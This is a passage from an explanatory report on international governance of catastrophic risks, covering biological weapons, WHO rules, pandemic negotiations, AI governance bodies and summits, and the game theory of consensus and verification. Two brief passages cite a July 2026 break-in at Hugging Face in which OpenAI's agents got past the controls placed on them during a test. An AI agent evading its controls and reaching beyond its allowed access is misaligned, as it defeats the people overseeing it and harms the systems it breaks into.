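| Climate change | UN framework convention, Paris Agreement, scientific panel, climate funds | Weak compliance; no mechanism for tipping points |
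| Ecological collapse | Over a thousand agreements, including an effective one on ozone | Fresh water, nitrogen, phosphorus and aerosols largely neglected |
| Asteroid impact | UN space committee, warning network, planning group of space agencies | Little preparation for surviving an impact |
| Solar geoengineering | Non-binding decisions, a ban on hostile uses | Almost no binding rules for civilian research or use |
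| Super-volcanic eruption | Scientific networks | No organisation with a mandate |
| Highly capable AI | Company self-regulation, expert groups | No direct coverage in international law |

Governance of global risks isn't proportional to the danger they pose. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that a super-volcanic eruption happens about once in 17,000 years and a globally catastrophic asteroid impact about once in several hundred thousand years, yet the arrangements for managing asteroid risk are much better. One likely reason is that space agencies can hope to deflect an asteroid, whereas nobody can stop an eruption. But that makes it more important to prepare for the aftermath of an eruption, and very little such preparation exists.

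Many institutions deal with climate change, but they still do not cover its most extreme forms. Mineur and colleagues point out that a coordinated international response begins once an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth exceeds 1 per cent. No comparable mechanism exists for a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's main circulation, which they consider far more likely.

The same weakness appears in most rows. Bodies that specialise in one danger concentrate on preventing or monitoring it, and leave survival and recovery to general disaster agencies, which work mainly on smaller natural disasters. A 2023 report for the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues), concluded that governance systems suit events of known frequency and manageable severity, but not worst cases. A nuclear war, an asteroid impact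 and a giant eruption could all darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide, so one plan for feeding people without normal harvests would help with all three. Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to coordinate such work.

The researchers' map records only which rules and organisations exist, and the size of each gap is their own judgement. They couldn't assess how much intelligence agencies tell each other about emerging dangers, and this sharing may fill some of the gaps out of public view.

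### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. Its main problem is the lack of an organisation to carry it out, rather than a lack of members. Membership reached 189 states in May 2025, according to CBW Events (2025).

According to Rhodes and Kemp (2019), the Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation with about 500 staff and a yearly budget of around €70 million. Its inspectors visit chemical sites. The Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people until member states added a fourth post in 2022. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the convention's annual budget at $1.4 million, roughly one-fiftieth of its chemical counterpart's. The unit organises meetings, collects the declarations that states choose to submit and helps governments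 apply the convention. It has no inspectors, because negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001.

States that secretly develop or store biological weapons face no routine international check under the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2022, Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of breaking the convention. It first used Article V, under which members consult each other about a complaint, but the meeting reached no consensus. It then used Article VI for the first time and asked the UN Security Council to investigate. The Council rejected the proposal, largely because the evidence was lacking (Sundaram and Mani, 2025, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*). Even a well-founded complaint could fail there, because any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts, but only when someone alleges that biological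 weapons have been used.

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group to strengthen it. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) records their decision to develop a mechanism for international cooperation and assistance. They are also negotiating a mechanism for reviewing advances in science and technology, and a larger support unit. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the group ended its December 2025 session without adopting a final report. By late August 2026 the group had agreed at least informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Its mandate had five working days left, which UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, Tenth Session* schedules for 7 to 11 December 2026.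 Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

Success in December wouldn't create an inspectorate. CBW Events (2026) reported that negotiators agreed earlier in the year on a paragraph about expanding the support unit but left the number of new staff blank. The text on verification sets out what future talks might cover, so the convention would gain staff and scientific advice well before any power to inspect.

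The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, yet biological weapons have not spread widely. CBW Events (2026) counts this as an underlying success of a treaty that commentators often call weak. Shared revulsion against such weapons and doubts about their military usefulness may restrain most governments. But the Soviet Union ran a very large secret programme after joining, and without inspections nobody can be sure how many other members have cheated.

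### What the World Health Organization can ask and what it can't compel

The WHO works under the International Health Regulations, which legally bind the governments of 196 states and territories. A government that finds a potential international health emergency must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. Governments assess how serious and unusual the event is, and whether it could spread abroad or disrupt travel and trade. The WHO can also act on reports from doctors, journalists or other countries. It then asks the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is serious enough to justify it, the WHO may share what it knows with other states.

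The WHO's Director-General then decides, after hearing a committee of experts, whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern. A declaration draws attention and can speed up access to emergency drugs and vaccines. It also allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations on matters such as testing and travel, but states don't have to follow them. A state that restricts travel more severely than the WHO recommends must explain its reasons, but the WHO can only ask it to reconsider. In early 2020 many governments restricted travel to and from China against the WHO's advice.

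The International Health Regulations give the WHO no right to enter a country. Its international team investigating the origin of COVID-19 reached Wuhan in January 2021, after long negotiations with China and more than a year after the first reports. The WHO also cannot fine or otherwise penalise a government that conceals an outbreak. Outside evaluations of a country's preparedness are voluntary. Sundaram and Mani cite research which found that many countries applied the regulations only in part, didn't know them well enough or deliberately ignored them.

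Amendments that took effect in September 2025 changed some of this. They added a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely or is likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies, and needs rapid joint action. This partly addresses critics' complaint that the older declaration was all or nothing. Each state must also name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. A new committee of states oversees implementation, and a financial mechanism is meant to help poorer countries pay for surveillance and preparedness.

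The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations didn't give the WHO inspectors or sanctions. The new committee helps and consults, and recommendations remain non-binding even in a pandemic emergency. The amendments therefore address shortages of money and coordination more than the WHO's lack of power. They also don't apply to the United States, which rejected them in July 2025. The United States, the WHO's largest contributor, then left the organisation in January 2026. Members had already cut the WHO's planned 2026–27 budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

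### The dispute over a UN emergency platform

A health agency can coordinate the medical response to a pandemic, but COVID-19 also closed schools, disrupted supply chains and pushed poor countries into debt. In 2021 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" for such complex global shocks, and set out the details in a policy brief in March 2023. The platform would be a set of rules, agreed beforehand, for bringing together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others as soon as a shock occurred. It would have no permanent staff or building. Participants would make commitments and be accountable for them, and the platform would close after a fixed period unless extended.

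UN Secretary-General Guterres asked states for standing authority to convene an emergency platform whenever a shock was large enough, after consulting the affected countries, regional organisations and the heads of the main UN bodies. This would save weeks of negotiation when delay does the most harm. Some governments objected that the authority would let him define an emergency without their approval, interfere in national affairs, or duplicate the work of the Security Council and specialised agencies.

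States settled on less in Action 54 of the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024. They asked the Secretary-General to consult them in drawing up protocols for convening emergency platforms, and to submit the protocols for their consideration. The protocols must include criteria for starting and ending a platform. A platform must be temporary, complement the existing UN bodies and respect national sovereignty. An armed conflict doesn't count as a complex global shock by itself, though its wider effects might.

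The Pact therefore gave the Secretary-General a drafting task but omitted the standing authority. Since then, work has focused on consulting states and preparing the protocols, and the original disagreement has continued over their details. A platform will save little time if the criteria require broad approval from governments before it can start. Even an automatic trigger would only bring the participants together, without obliging any of them to release vaccines, grain or money.

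### International bodies for AI

In September 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General counted membership in seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN, in *Governing AI for Humanity*. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. The UN has since created two bodies that involve its whole membership. Several other organisations now work on AI as well:

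| Body | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Assess evidence and publish reports |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society | Discuss, compare practices and publish a summary |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government AI institutes and similar bodies from several countries | Run joint tests and agree on methods |
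| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | Cooperate on beneficial, safe and fair AI |
| European Commission's AI Office | Part of the EU's executive | Investigate and fine developers that sell in the EU |

The General Assembly set the terms for the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 and appointed the panel's experts in February 2026 over American objections. The experts serve for three years, and no more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation. Their reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, and their mandate excludes military AI. They have no right to see a company's models or internal test results. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The dialogue, which can't adopt binding rules, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

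The network of national institutes, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has more technical expertise. It ran a joint test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) in 2025 and published shared practices for automated evaluations in February 2026. The network has no legal powers, so an institute needs either authority under national law or the developer's consent to examine a model.

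The EU has the strongest powers over frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers matter outside Europe because large developers want European customers. But they depend on developers wanting access to the EU market, so the Commission has less influence over a model that a company in California or Beijing uses only internally. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, came from a test rather than a product on sale.

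The UN dialogue has closed much of the membership gap that the advisory body described, at least for discussion. Most of the 118 countries still have no part in testing models. No global body can inspect a developer or stop a dangerous training run.

### How ready countries are to share warnings

International bodies also depend on what their members can do at home. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), using public information up to 31 August 2026. Researchers from Renmin University and Cambridge led the work.

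The researchers divided readiness into 22 capacities and looked for up to ten specific facts under each, such as whether the law requires companies to report AI incidents. Certain combinations of facts placed a country in one of five tiers, S, A, B, C or D. The researchers treated the top two, S and A, as "relatively stable arrangements". They didn't add the results into a total score for any country. A selection of the results:

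| Capacity | Countries in tier S or A, out of 24 |
|---|---:|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | 14 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | 7 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 |
| Controls on deployment | 5 |

Twice as many countries do well at taking part in international mechanisms as do well at exchanging warnings and practising a joint response. This gap matters because an attack method that works against one company's AI may soon work against another's in a different country. If the first country's government has no reporting system, it may have no warning to pass on to the second.

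The two low scores need to be read against the tier criteria. To reach tier A for incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of having handled a specific AI incident since 2024. A country with a good law but no published case gets tier B. The test is lenient about near misses, since a country can reach even tier S without covering them.

The tier A rating for cross-border notification reflects participation in joint exercises more than notification itself. It requires participation in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, plus either a sharing agreement or a joint safety notice. A government that exchanges warnings every week but has never joined an exercise would miss tier A, while one that has joined an exercise and co-signed some guidance would reach it without any agreement to notify others.

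The count also leaves out confidential arrangements and general cybersecurity rules that don't mention AI, even though such rules might cover many AI incidents. France, Germany and Italy all receive credit for the same EU laws. Countries with little public information were less likely to be in the sample, so these 24 may be better prepared than the rest of the world. The figures are reasonable evidence that formal channels for AI warnings are rare, but they can't show how quickly a real warning would travel.

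### One central body or many overlapping ones

The growing number of AI governance bodies could be a sign of disorder or of healthy experimentation. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to compare centralised and decentralised governance.

The two main arguments for a central organisation are that it would have more political weight and be more efficient. Small, scattered bodies tend to give way to stronger ones, as environmental treaties have often given way to trade rules. Every extra forum also requires delegates, experts and travel. Rich countries can afford to attend them all, but poor countries with small delegations can't, so fragmentation can exclude them even from meetings that are open to them.

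Cihon and colleagues gave several arguments against centralisation. A large organisation takes years to negotiate and is hard to change afterwards, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes within months. It also has to choose between strict rules that important countries reject and weak rules that everyone accepts. A central body could also lock in a bad design, which they considered worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue and recommended watching whether the separate bodies began to organise themselves.

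Robert Keohane and David Victor were more positive about overlapping institutions in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). A regime complex is a set of loosely connected bodies that deal with the same problem. Keohane and Victor argued that it can adapt better than a single comprehensive treaty, because different groups of countries can adopt different rules for different parts of the problem and revise them separately. If one forum is blocked, work can continue in another. The AI institutes, for example, didn't have to wait for all 193 UN members to agree on a testing method.

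The drawback is that governments can choose the forum that suits them. In August 2026 some delegates to the biological weapons talks were privately wondering whether to move the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, according to CBW Events. The move could save plans for scientific advice and for investigating alleged attacks. But the protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, so the work would no longer be tied to the ban on developing and stockpiling them.

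Evidence from AI governance since 2020 supports both sides. The institutes have agreed on some shared methods, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has published a common format for reporting AI incidents, both of which are signs of self-organisation. But the World AI Cooperation Organization was founded in Shanghai in the same month as the first UN dialogue, with partly overlapping purposes, and few countries have practised a joint response to an AI emergency.

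The choice between one body and many matters less than the powers states are willing to give them. Chemical and biological weapons each have one main convention with nearly universal membership, but only the chemical one has inspectors. For AI, existing bodies could exchange incident reports without a new central organisation if their members agreed on a format and a duty to report. But stopping a dangerous training run would require the consent of the few countries where frontier developers work, whichever organisation gave the order.

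## How a lack of political consensus blocks or weakens agreements

International bodies get their powers from states, which often can't agree on what powers to grant. The disagreement usually starts over who will pay and who will gain. When a decision requires consensus, the least willing government can block or weaken the text. Domestic politics also limits agreements, because a deal achieves little if a parliament at home rejects it.

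Governments can fail to agree on a treaty even when they all accept that the danger is real. A coal exporter and a low-lying island nation may accept the same climate science but want different treaties. Countries with and without vaccine factories may fear the next pandemic equally but disagree about who should get the first doses.

### Consensus and the least willing state

Most global negotiations work by consensus, which means that a text passes if no government formally objects, even if some dislike it. Suppose each of the UN's 193 members has a 98 per cent chance of accepting a text and decides independently. The chance that all of them accept is 0.98 to the power of 193, or about 2 per cent. A two-thirds majority, which needs only 129 states, would be practically certain, because on average only about four would refuse.

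| Chance that each state accepts | All 193 accept | At least 129 accept |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.9% | 82% | practically certain |
| 99% | 14% | practically certain |
| 98% | 2% | practically certain |
| 90% | about 1 in 700 million | practically certain |
| 70% | practically impossible | about 85% |

Governments follow allies and regional groups rather than deciding independently, which makes unanimity easier. If the 193 states followed 20 leaders, each with a 0.98 probability of accepting, the chance of unanimity would be 67 per cent. But a government that is willing to accept a text may still threaten to veto it to win a concession.

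The calculation also assumes a fixed text, whereas negotiators rewrite a draft until the objections stop. Consensus therefore often produces a weak agreement instead of none. Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, called this the "law of the least ambitious program" in 1980. If every important party must agree, and each judges a measure only on its own merits, they will adopt no more than the least enthusiastic party accepts. For example, if five states negotiating a uniform cut in emissions would accept at most 10, 40, 50, 60 and 80 per cent respectively, consensus would produce a cut of 10 per cent.

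Negotiators can try to avoid either of the two conditions in Underdal's law. They can offer the reluctant state money, technology or a concession on another subject, so that it no longer judges the measure on its merits alone, or they can stop requiring everyone's agreement.

### What majority voting costs

If four votes out of five were enough, the states in the example could adopt a cut of 40 per cent. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so the reluctant state would stay out and cut nothing. If that state produces 80 per cent of the emissions, the stricter treaty reduces total emissions by only 8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under the weak one. The stricter treaty reduces emissions more only if the reluctant state produces less than 75 per cent of them.

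The other 191 UN members could outvote the United States and China on frontier AI, but they would still have no direct control over most of the leading developers.

In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Supporters got around this by taking the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have all ratified it, so any one of them, including India, can prevent it from taking effect. Thirty years after the vote, the treaty still isn't in force.

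### Ratification at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiations as two-level games in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Negotiators bargain with each other at one level and with their own legislatures, parties and interest groups at the other. Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the agreements a government could get ratified at home. A deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap, so each additional domestic obstacle makes a deal less likely.

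In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block one. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. In the last hours of the 2015 Paris climate talks, American diplomats insisted that rich countries "should", not "shall", adopt economy-wide emissions targets, because a binding duty would have required a Senate vote they expected to lose. Expected opposition in the Senate thus changed the text of an agreement that covers almost every country.

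Putnam also pointed out that a small win-set can be an advantage, since a negotiator can truthfully say that the legislature will accept nothing more. Governments therefore have a reason to exaggerate their difficulties at home. If several do so, they may miss a deal that all of them could have ratified.

### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

WHO members began negotiating a pandemic treaty in December 2021, when COVID-19 was still killing thousands of people a day. They finished the main text on 16 April 2025, after 13 formal rounds (IISD, 2025). The text covers prevention, stronger health systems, the transfer of technology to poorer countries, and a supply network for medical products. It also states that the WHO gains no authority to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans, a provision meant to calm fears about sovereignty.

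*Country After Country Endorse Pandemic Agreement in Enormous Show of Support* (Cullinan, 2025) describes pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) as the most controversial aspect of the three years of talks on the pandemic agreement. Under PABS, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would get a share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies developed from them. This kind of linkage can get around Underdal's law, because each side gives up something the other wants, but it also gave the negotiators more to disagree about. Members adopted the main text without settling PABS and left the details to an annex.

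World Health Organization member states had hoped to adopt the Pandemic Agreement by consensus, but Slovakia demanded a vote in committee on 19 May 2025. The committee approved the agreement with 124 votes in favour, none against and 11 abstentions, while 46 countries were absent, according to Third World Network's *Pandemic Agreement Adopted by Vote; All Eyes on PABS Annex* (2025). Approval required 83 votes, two-thirds of those cast. The full assembly adopted the agreement the next day without another vote.

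The abstaining governments wanted incompatible things. Iran objected that the text lacked binding commitments on access to medicines and on technology transfer. Italy stressed the sovereignty of states in public health. Poland hadn't completed its domestic review. Slovakia called the agreement legally incomplete without its annex and complained that negotiators had ignored proposals to protect sovereignty. A stronger text might have won over Iran but would have made Italy more uneasy. Third World Network also reports that Slovakia had raised none of its concerns during the years of negotiation, and that five of the eleven abstainers belonged to the EU, which had pressed developing countries for compromises to get the deal finished. (Its list of abstainers includes Guatemala, where IISD has Egypt.)

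The United States didn't take part in the vote on the WHO pandemic agreement because it had started to withdraw from the organization in January 2025. In a video message, its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the assembly that the agreement would "lock in all of the dysfunction" of the WHO's pandemic response, according to UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025). No voting rule could have prevented the US withdrawal, which leaves an agreement about sharing vaccines without one of the countries that develop and produce the most.

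### The annex on pathogens and vaccines

No country can sign the agreement until members adopt the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The main text already sets a target for participating manufacturers to make 20 per cent of their real-time production available to the WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. African countries had wanted a higher share but accepted this as a first step.

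The remaining dispute is over what obliges manufacturers to deliver. Most developing countries want each company to sign a standard, legally binding contract. African countries favour regional centres that would keep control of the data and release it only to companies that had signed with the WHO. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that the EU opposes such contracts and that its chief negotiator has criticised them as a "transactional approach". Developed countries have also pushed for anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* (Hindustan Times, July 2026).

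A company can design a vaccine from a pathogen's genetic sequence alone, so if it downloads the sequence anonymously, nobody can ask it to contribute its share of the doses. A country that reports an outbreak also gives up its samples in the first days, while the vaccines arrive months later, when every government that hosts a factory is under pressure to keep them. Developing countries therefore want the manufacturers' obligation to share doses in place before they hand anything over.

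Opponents argue that requiring a signature before access could delay researchers when days matter, and that companies that dislike the terms might not take part. Japan warned in 2025 that without industry's support the agreement would be "a castle in the air". Switzerland, which has a large pharmaceutical industry to protect, wants benefit-sharing to be voluntary.

Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026 and got another year, according to the WHO statement reprinted in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), Ramakrishnan reports that in September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", what countries must do when they detect one, and which laboratories and databases would take part. Delegates told him they saw no reason to rush,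 given the stakes.

The ninth round of talks on the WHO pandemic agreement ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. According to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), negotiators reported significant progress, including on how to share benefits within a legally binding system, and scheduled three more rounds for January, February and March. They hope to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. If they do, the talks will have lasted nearly five and a half years, and countries will still have to ratify the agreement.

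WHO members could in principle outvote the EU on the annex, but European companies make many of the vaccines it is supposed to share. If the EU then refused to ratify the annex, developing countries would have better terms on paper but might receive fewer doses.

### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also held four summits on AI. The joint statements have gained signatories since the first summit, but they no longer include passages on catastrophic risk.

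| Summit | Signatories | Catastrophic risk in the text | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries | Names it directly | None among the leading AI powers |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | Describes severe risks and plans thresholds | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No passage on it | United States, United Kingdom |
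| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | No passage on it | None among the leading AI powers |

At Bletchley Park in England, the United States and China both signed a declaration that AI had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", UKTN (2023) reported. The declaration singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology and mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). It did not commit any of the signatories to a specific limit.

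At the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the ministers' statement, the most specific of the series, governments named the danger of AI systems evading human oversight and promised to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless developers reduced them. China attended but didn't sign. Sixteen companies separately promised to set such thresholds for their own models.

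At the Paris summit, the hosts turned to access, jobs and sustainability. In their statement, they praised the earlier summits' work on safety in one sentence but set out no next step on severe risks. The American vice president, J.D. Vance, warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry, and his government refused to sign. The British government also refused, but for a nearly opposite reason. It said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't deal well enough with national security.

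India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration, up from an early count of 88. The declaration never mentions "risk" or "safety", and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times, including to describe a platform for sharing security tools and principles for retraining workers. Brookings considers the American endorsement noteworthy because the United States had refused to endorse the Paris text. The fifth summit is due in Geneva in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026).

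This sequence seems to fit Underdal's law, since a text for 90 countries was always likely to demand less than one for 28. But the proposals also changed for other reasons. France and India chose broader themes because they wanted investment and wider access to the technology, and the United States elected a new government between the Seoul and Paris summits. Four summits are too few to separate these causes. The declarations are also an incomplete measure of cooperation, since the national AI institutes continued their joint testing while the declarations got weaker.

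### The American position in 2026

"We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser and head of the American delegation in New Delhi, according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*. He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He also claimed that measures taken in the name of safety increase the danger of "tyrannical control". In the official text of his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he credits Vance with trying to move the debate "from safety to opportunity".

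In June the State Department presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Washington meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on technology supply chains. The department's under secretary for economic affairs, Jacob Helberg, said governments shouldn't approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In late September President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026).

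This position leaves room for some rules. Brookings notes that Kratsios also called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and said that the administration was working with Congress on a national framework. The government has since opened a dialogue on AI with China and signed a voluntary accord with American developers. It objects most firmly to global bodies with authority over AI and to anything that slows development. As long as that holds, a global agreement that includes the United States probably can't set binding limits on frontier AI.

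### Whether agreement needs a crisis

Chatham House, a London research institute, concludes that a substantive and durable system for governing AI may emerge only after a crisis, when the political damage from inaction clearly outweighs the drawbacks of coordination. It argues that the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty, and that China can't accept outsiders inspecting confidential models. International bodies lack the power to overrule either country, and the UN's reliance on consensus tends to reduce texts to what every member will accept. Private companies have far more money and expertise than the agencies meant to regulate them. Governments also increasingly disagree about basic facts, and therefore about whether a problem exists.

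The record of earlier crises is mixed:

| Crisis | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | A direct line between Washington and Moscow, and a ban on all but underground nuclear tests | Under 10 months |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Two conventions, on warning other countries and on helping them | 5 months |
| Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | No revival of talks on inspections for biological weapons | – |
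| SARS outbreak, 2002–03 | Revised International Health Regulations | 2 years |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | A non-binding declaration, after a proposed treaty amendment failed | 4 years |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Amended health regulations; a Pandemic Agreement that no country can yet sign | 4 years; unfinished after nearly 7 |

The quick agreements required little of the states that signed them. A government that warns its neighbours about a radioactive cloud suffers some embarrassment but gives up no territory, weapons or industry. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on inspections, even though they had come close to nuclear war the year before. COVID-19 killed around seven million people by the official count and brought the world economy almost to a halt, yet governments still disagree about who must hand over vaccines. The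 annex is still unfinished, which shows that the political damage from inaction isn't enough by itself to produce agreement.

Preparation seems to matter as much as crisis in reaching agreements. American and Soviet diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, experts had written guidelines on nuclear warnings and assistance before Chernobyl, and the WHO had been revising its regulations since 1995, long before SARS. In each case, a crisis pushed governments to finish work already under way.

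Governments can reach agreement without a crisis. They agreed to keep Antarctica free of military activity in 1959 and nuclear weapons out of orbit in 1967, before any disaster had occurred in either place. A crisis can also make agreement harder. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed that nuclear weapons were valuable as well as destructive, and an American plan for international control of atomic energy failed within two years.

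These cases are hand-picked, and Chatham House could answer that the failures weren't severe enough, though that would make the theory very hard to test. The evidence better fits a more modest version of the theory, in which a crisis helps governments adopt undemanding measures that somebody has already drafted, but does much less for measures that require powerful states to give up something they value. If so, an agreement to report AI incidents could pass after a moderately serious accident, but an agreement to limit training would still face China's objection to inspections and America's objection to slowing development. Waiting for a crisis is also an odd strategy for dealing with loss of control over AI, because the first large crisis might leave nobody able to negotiate.

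### When disagreement is reasonable

Governments may disagree because they have honestly reached different conclusions about a risk. Suppose that slowing AI development would cost $1 trillion and halve the probability of a disaster that would cost $500 trillion. A government that puts the initial probability at 5 per cent expects the slowdown to avoid $12.5 trillion in losses and should support it. One that puts it at 0.1 per cent expects to avoid only $0.25 trillion and should refuse. Neither is free riding, and the second would refuse even if every other country promised to comply.

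Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in detail for the lower estimate in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work, however fast the models improve. They think people can keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and restrictions on what a system may do. They oppose policies that would confine powerful AI to a few trusted actors, because they think such policies are hard to enforce and concentrate power. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse and accidents.

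The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against relying on ordinary controls, because OpenAI had such controls and its agents got past them. It is weaker evidence against the prediction of slow change, which is mainly about how quickly the rest of the economy adopts AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour monitoring AI's uses and failures to reduce uncertainty. People who put the risk at 5 per cent want that too, so disagreement about the size of the risk needn't block an agreement to share information about accidents.

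Sovereignty is a separate objection. Voters can't remove the head of an international agency for handling a pandemic badly, as they can a national government. The consensus rule protects small countries as well as large ones, and many countries would never join a body that could bind them against their will. The economist Bryan Caplan raised a concern similar to Kratsios's warning about tyranny. He argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government would make a permanent dictatorship more likely, because rival states are one of the main things that bring dictatorships down.

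These arguments are strongest against a global authority with power over who may build AI, and very weak against a duty to report accidents. They are less credible when a government repeats them after the text has addressed them. The Pandemic Agreement explicitly denies the WHO any power over national laws, yet many of President Trump's supporters still call it a "power grab", according to Cullinan. One way to judge an objection is to ask which change to the text would satisfy the government that raised it. Iran could name the commitments it wanted and Poland needed time for its review, while Slovakia objected at the end to provisions it had not challenged for three years.

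Sovereignty also has a limit when a danger crosses borders. People in Kenya have no vote on how carefully a company in California tests its AI models, and a government that refuses all common rules makes that choice for people abroad as well as for its own citizens.

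## Distrust, verification and accountability

A government can want an agreement, have its parliament's support, and still refuse to sign because it doesn't believe the other side will comply. Lack of trust and accountability ranked third among the barriers in both UN surveys, but respondents could have been thinking of distrust in several different relationships. States doubt that their rivals will keep their word, citizens doubt that their governments are honest or competent, and both governments and citizens doubt that companies do what they promise.

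Different kinds of distrust need different remedies. Inspectors can reassure a rival state, but they won't persuade a frightened parent to vaccinate a child. A parliament can turn a company's promise into law, with fines for breaking it.

### Why a deal that both sides want can fail

Suppose two rival states are racing to build a dangerous weapon. If both stopped, each would gain 10 compared with both carrying on. If one secretly continued while the other stopped, it would gain 30 and the other would fall far behind. But if inspectors caught the cheat early enough, the other state would restart its programme and the cheat would gain nothing.

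If p is the probability of catching a cheat in time, cheating is worth 30 × (1 − p) on average. Keeping the promise is worth 10, so a state keeps it only if p is at least two-thirds. At p = 50 per cent, cheating is worth 15, so each government expects the other to cheat. Neither signs, and both miss out on the 10 they could have had. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the parties can't credibly promise to do something they will later have a reason not to do.

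In the ten-country example, a country lost some money if it paid and others didn't, but here a country that keeps its word may end up at the mercy of one that doesn't.

Detecting a violation quickly matters as much as detecting it with certainty. Negotiators set the limits in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal so that Iran would need about a year, rather than two or three months, to produce enough uranium for a bomb, giving other governments time to respond. An AI company can finish a large training run in a few months, so an annual inspection might not discover the run until the model was complete.

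### Inspections that reveal too much

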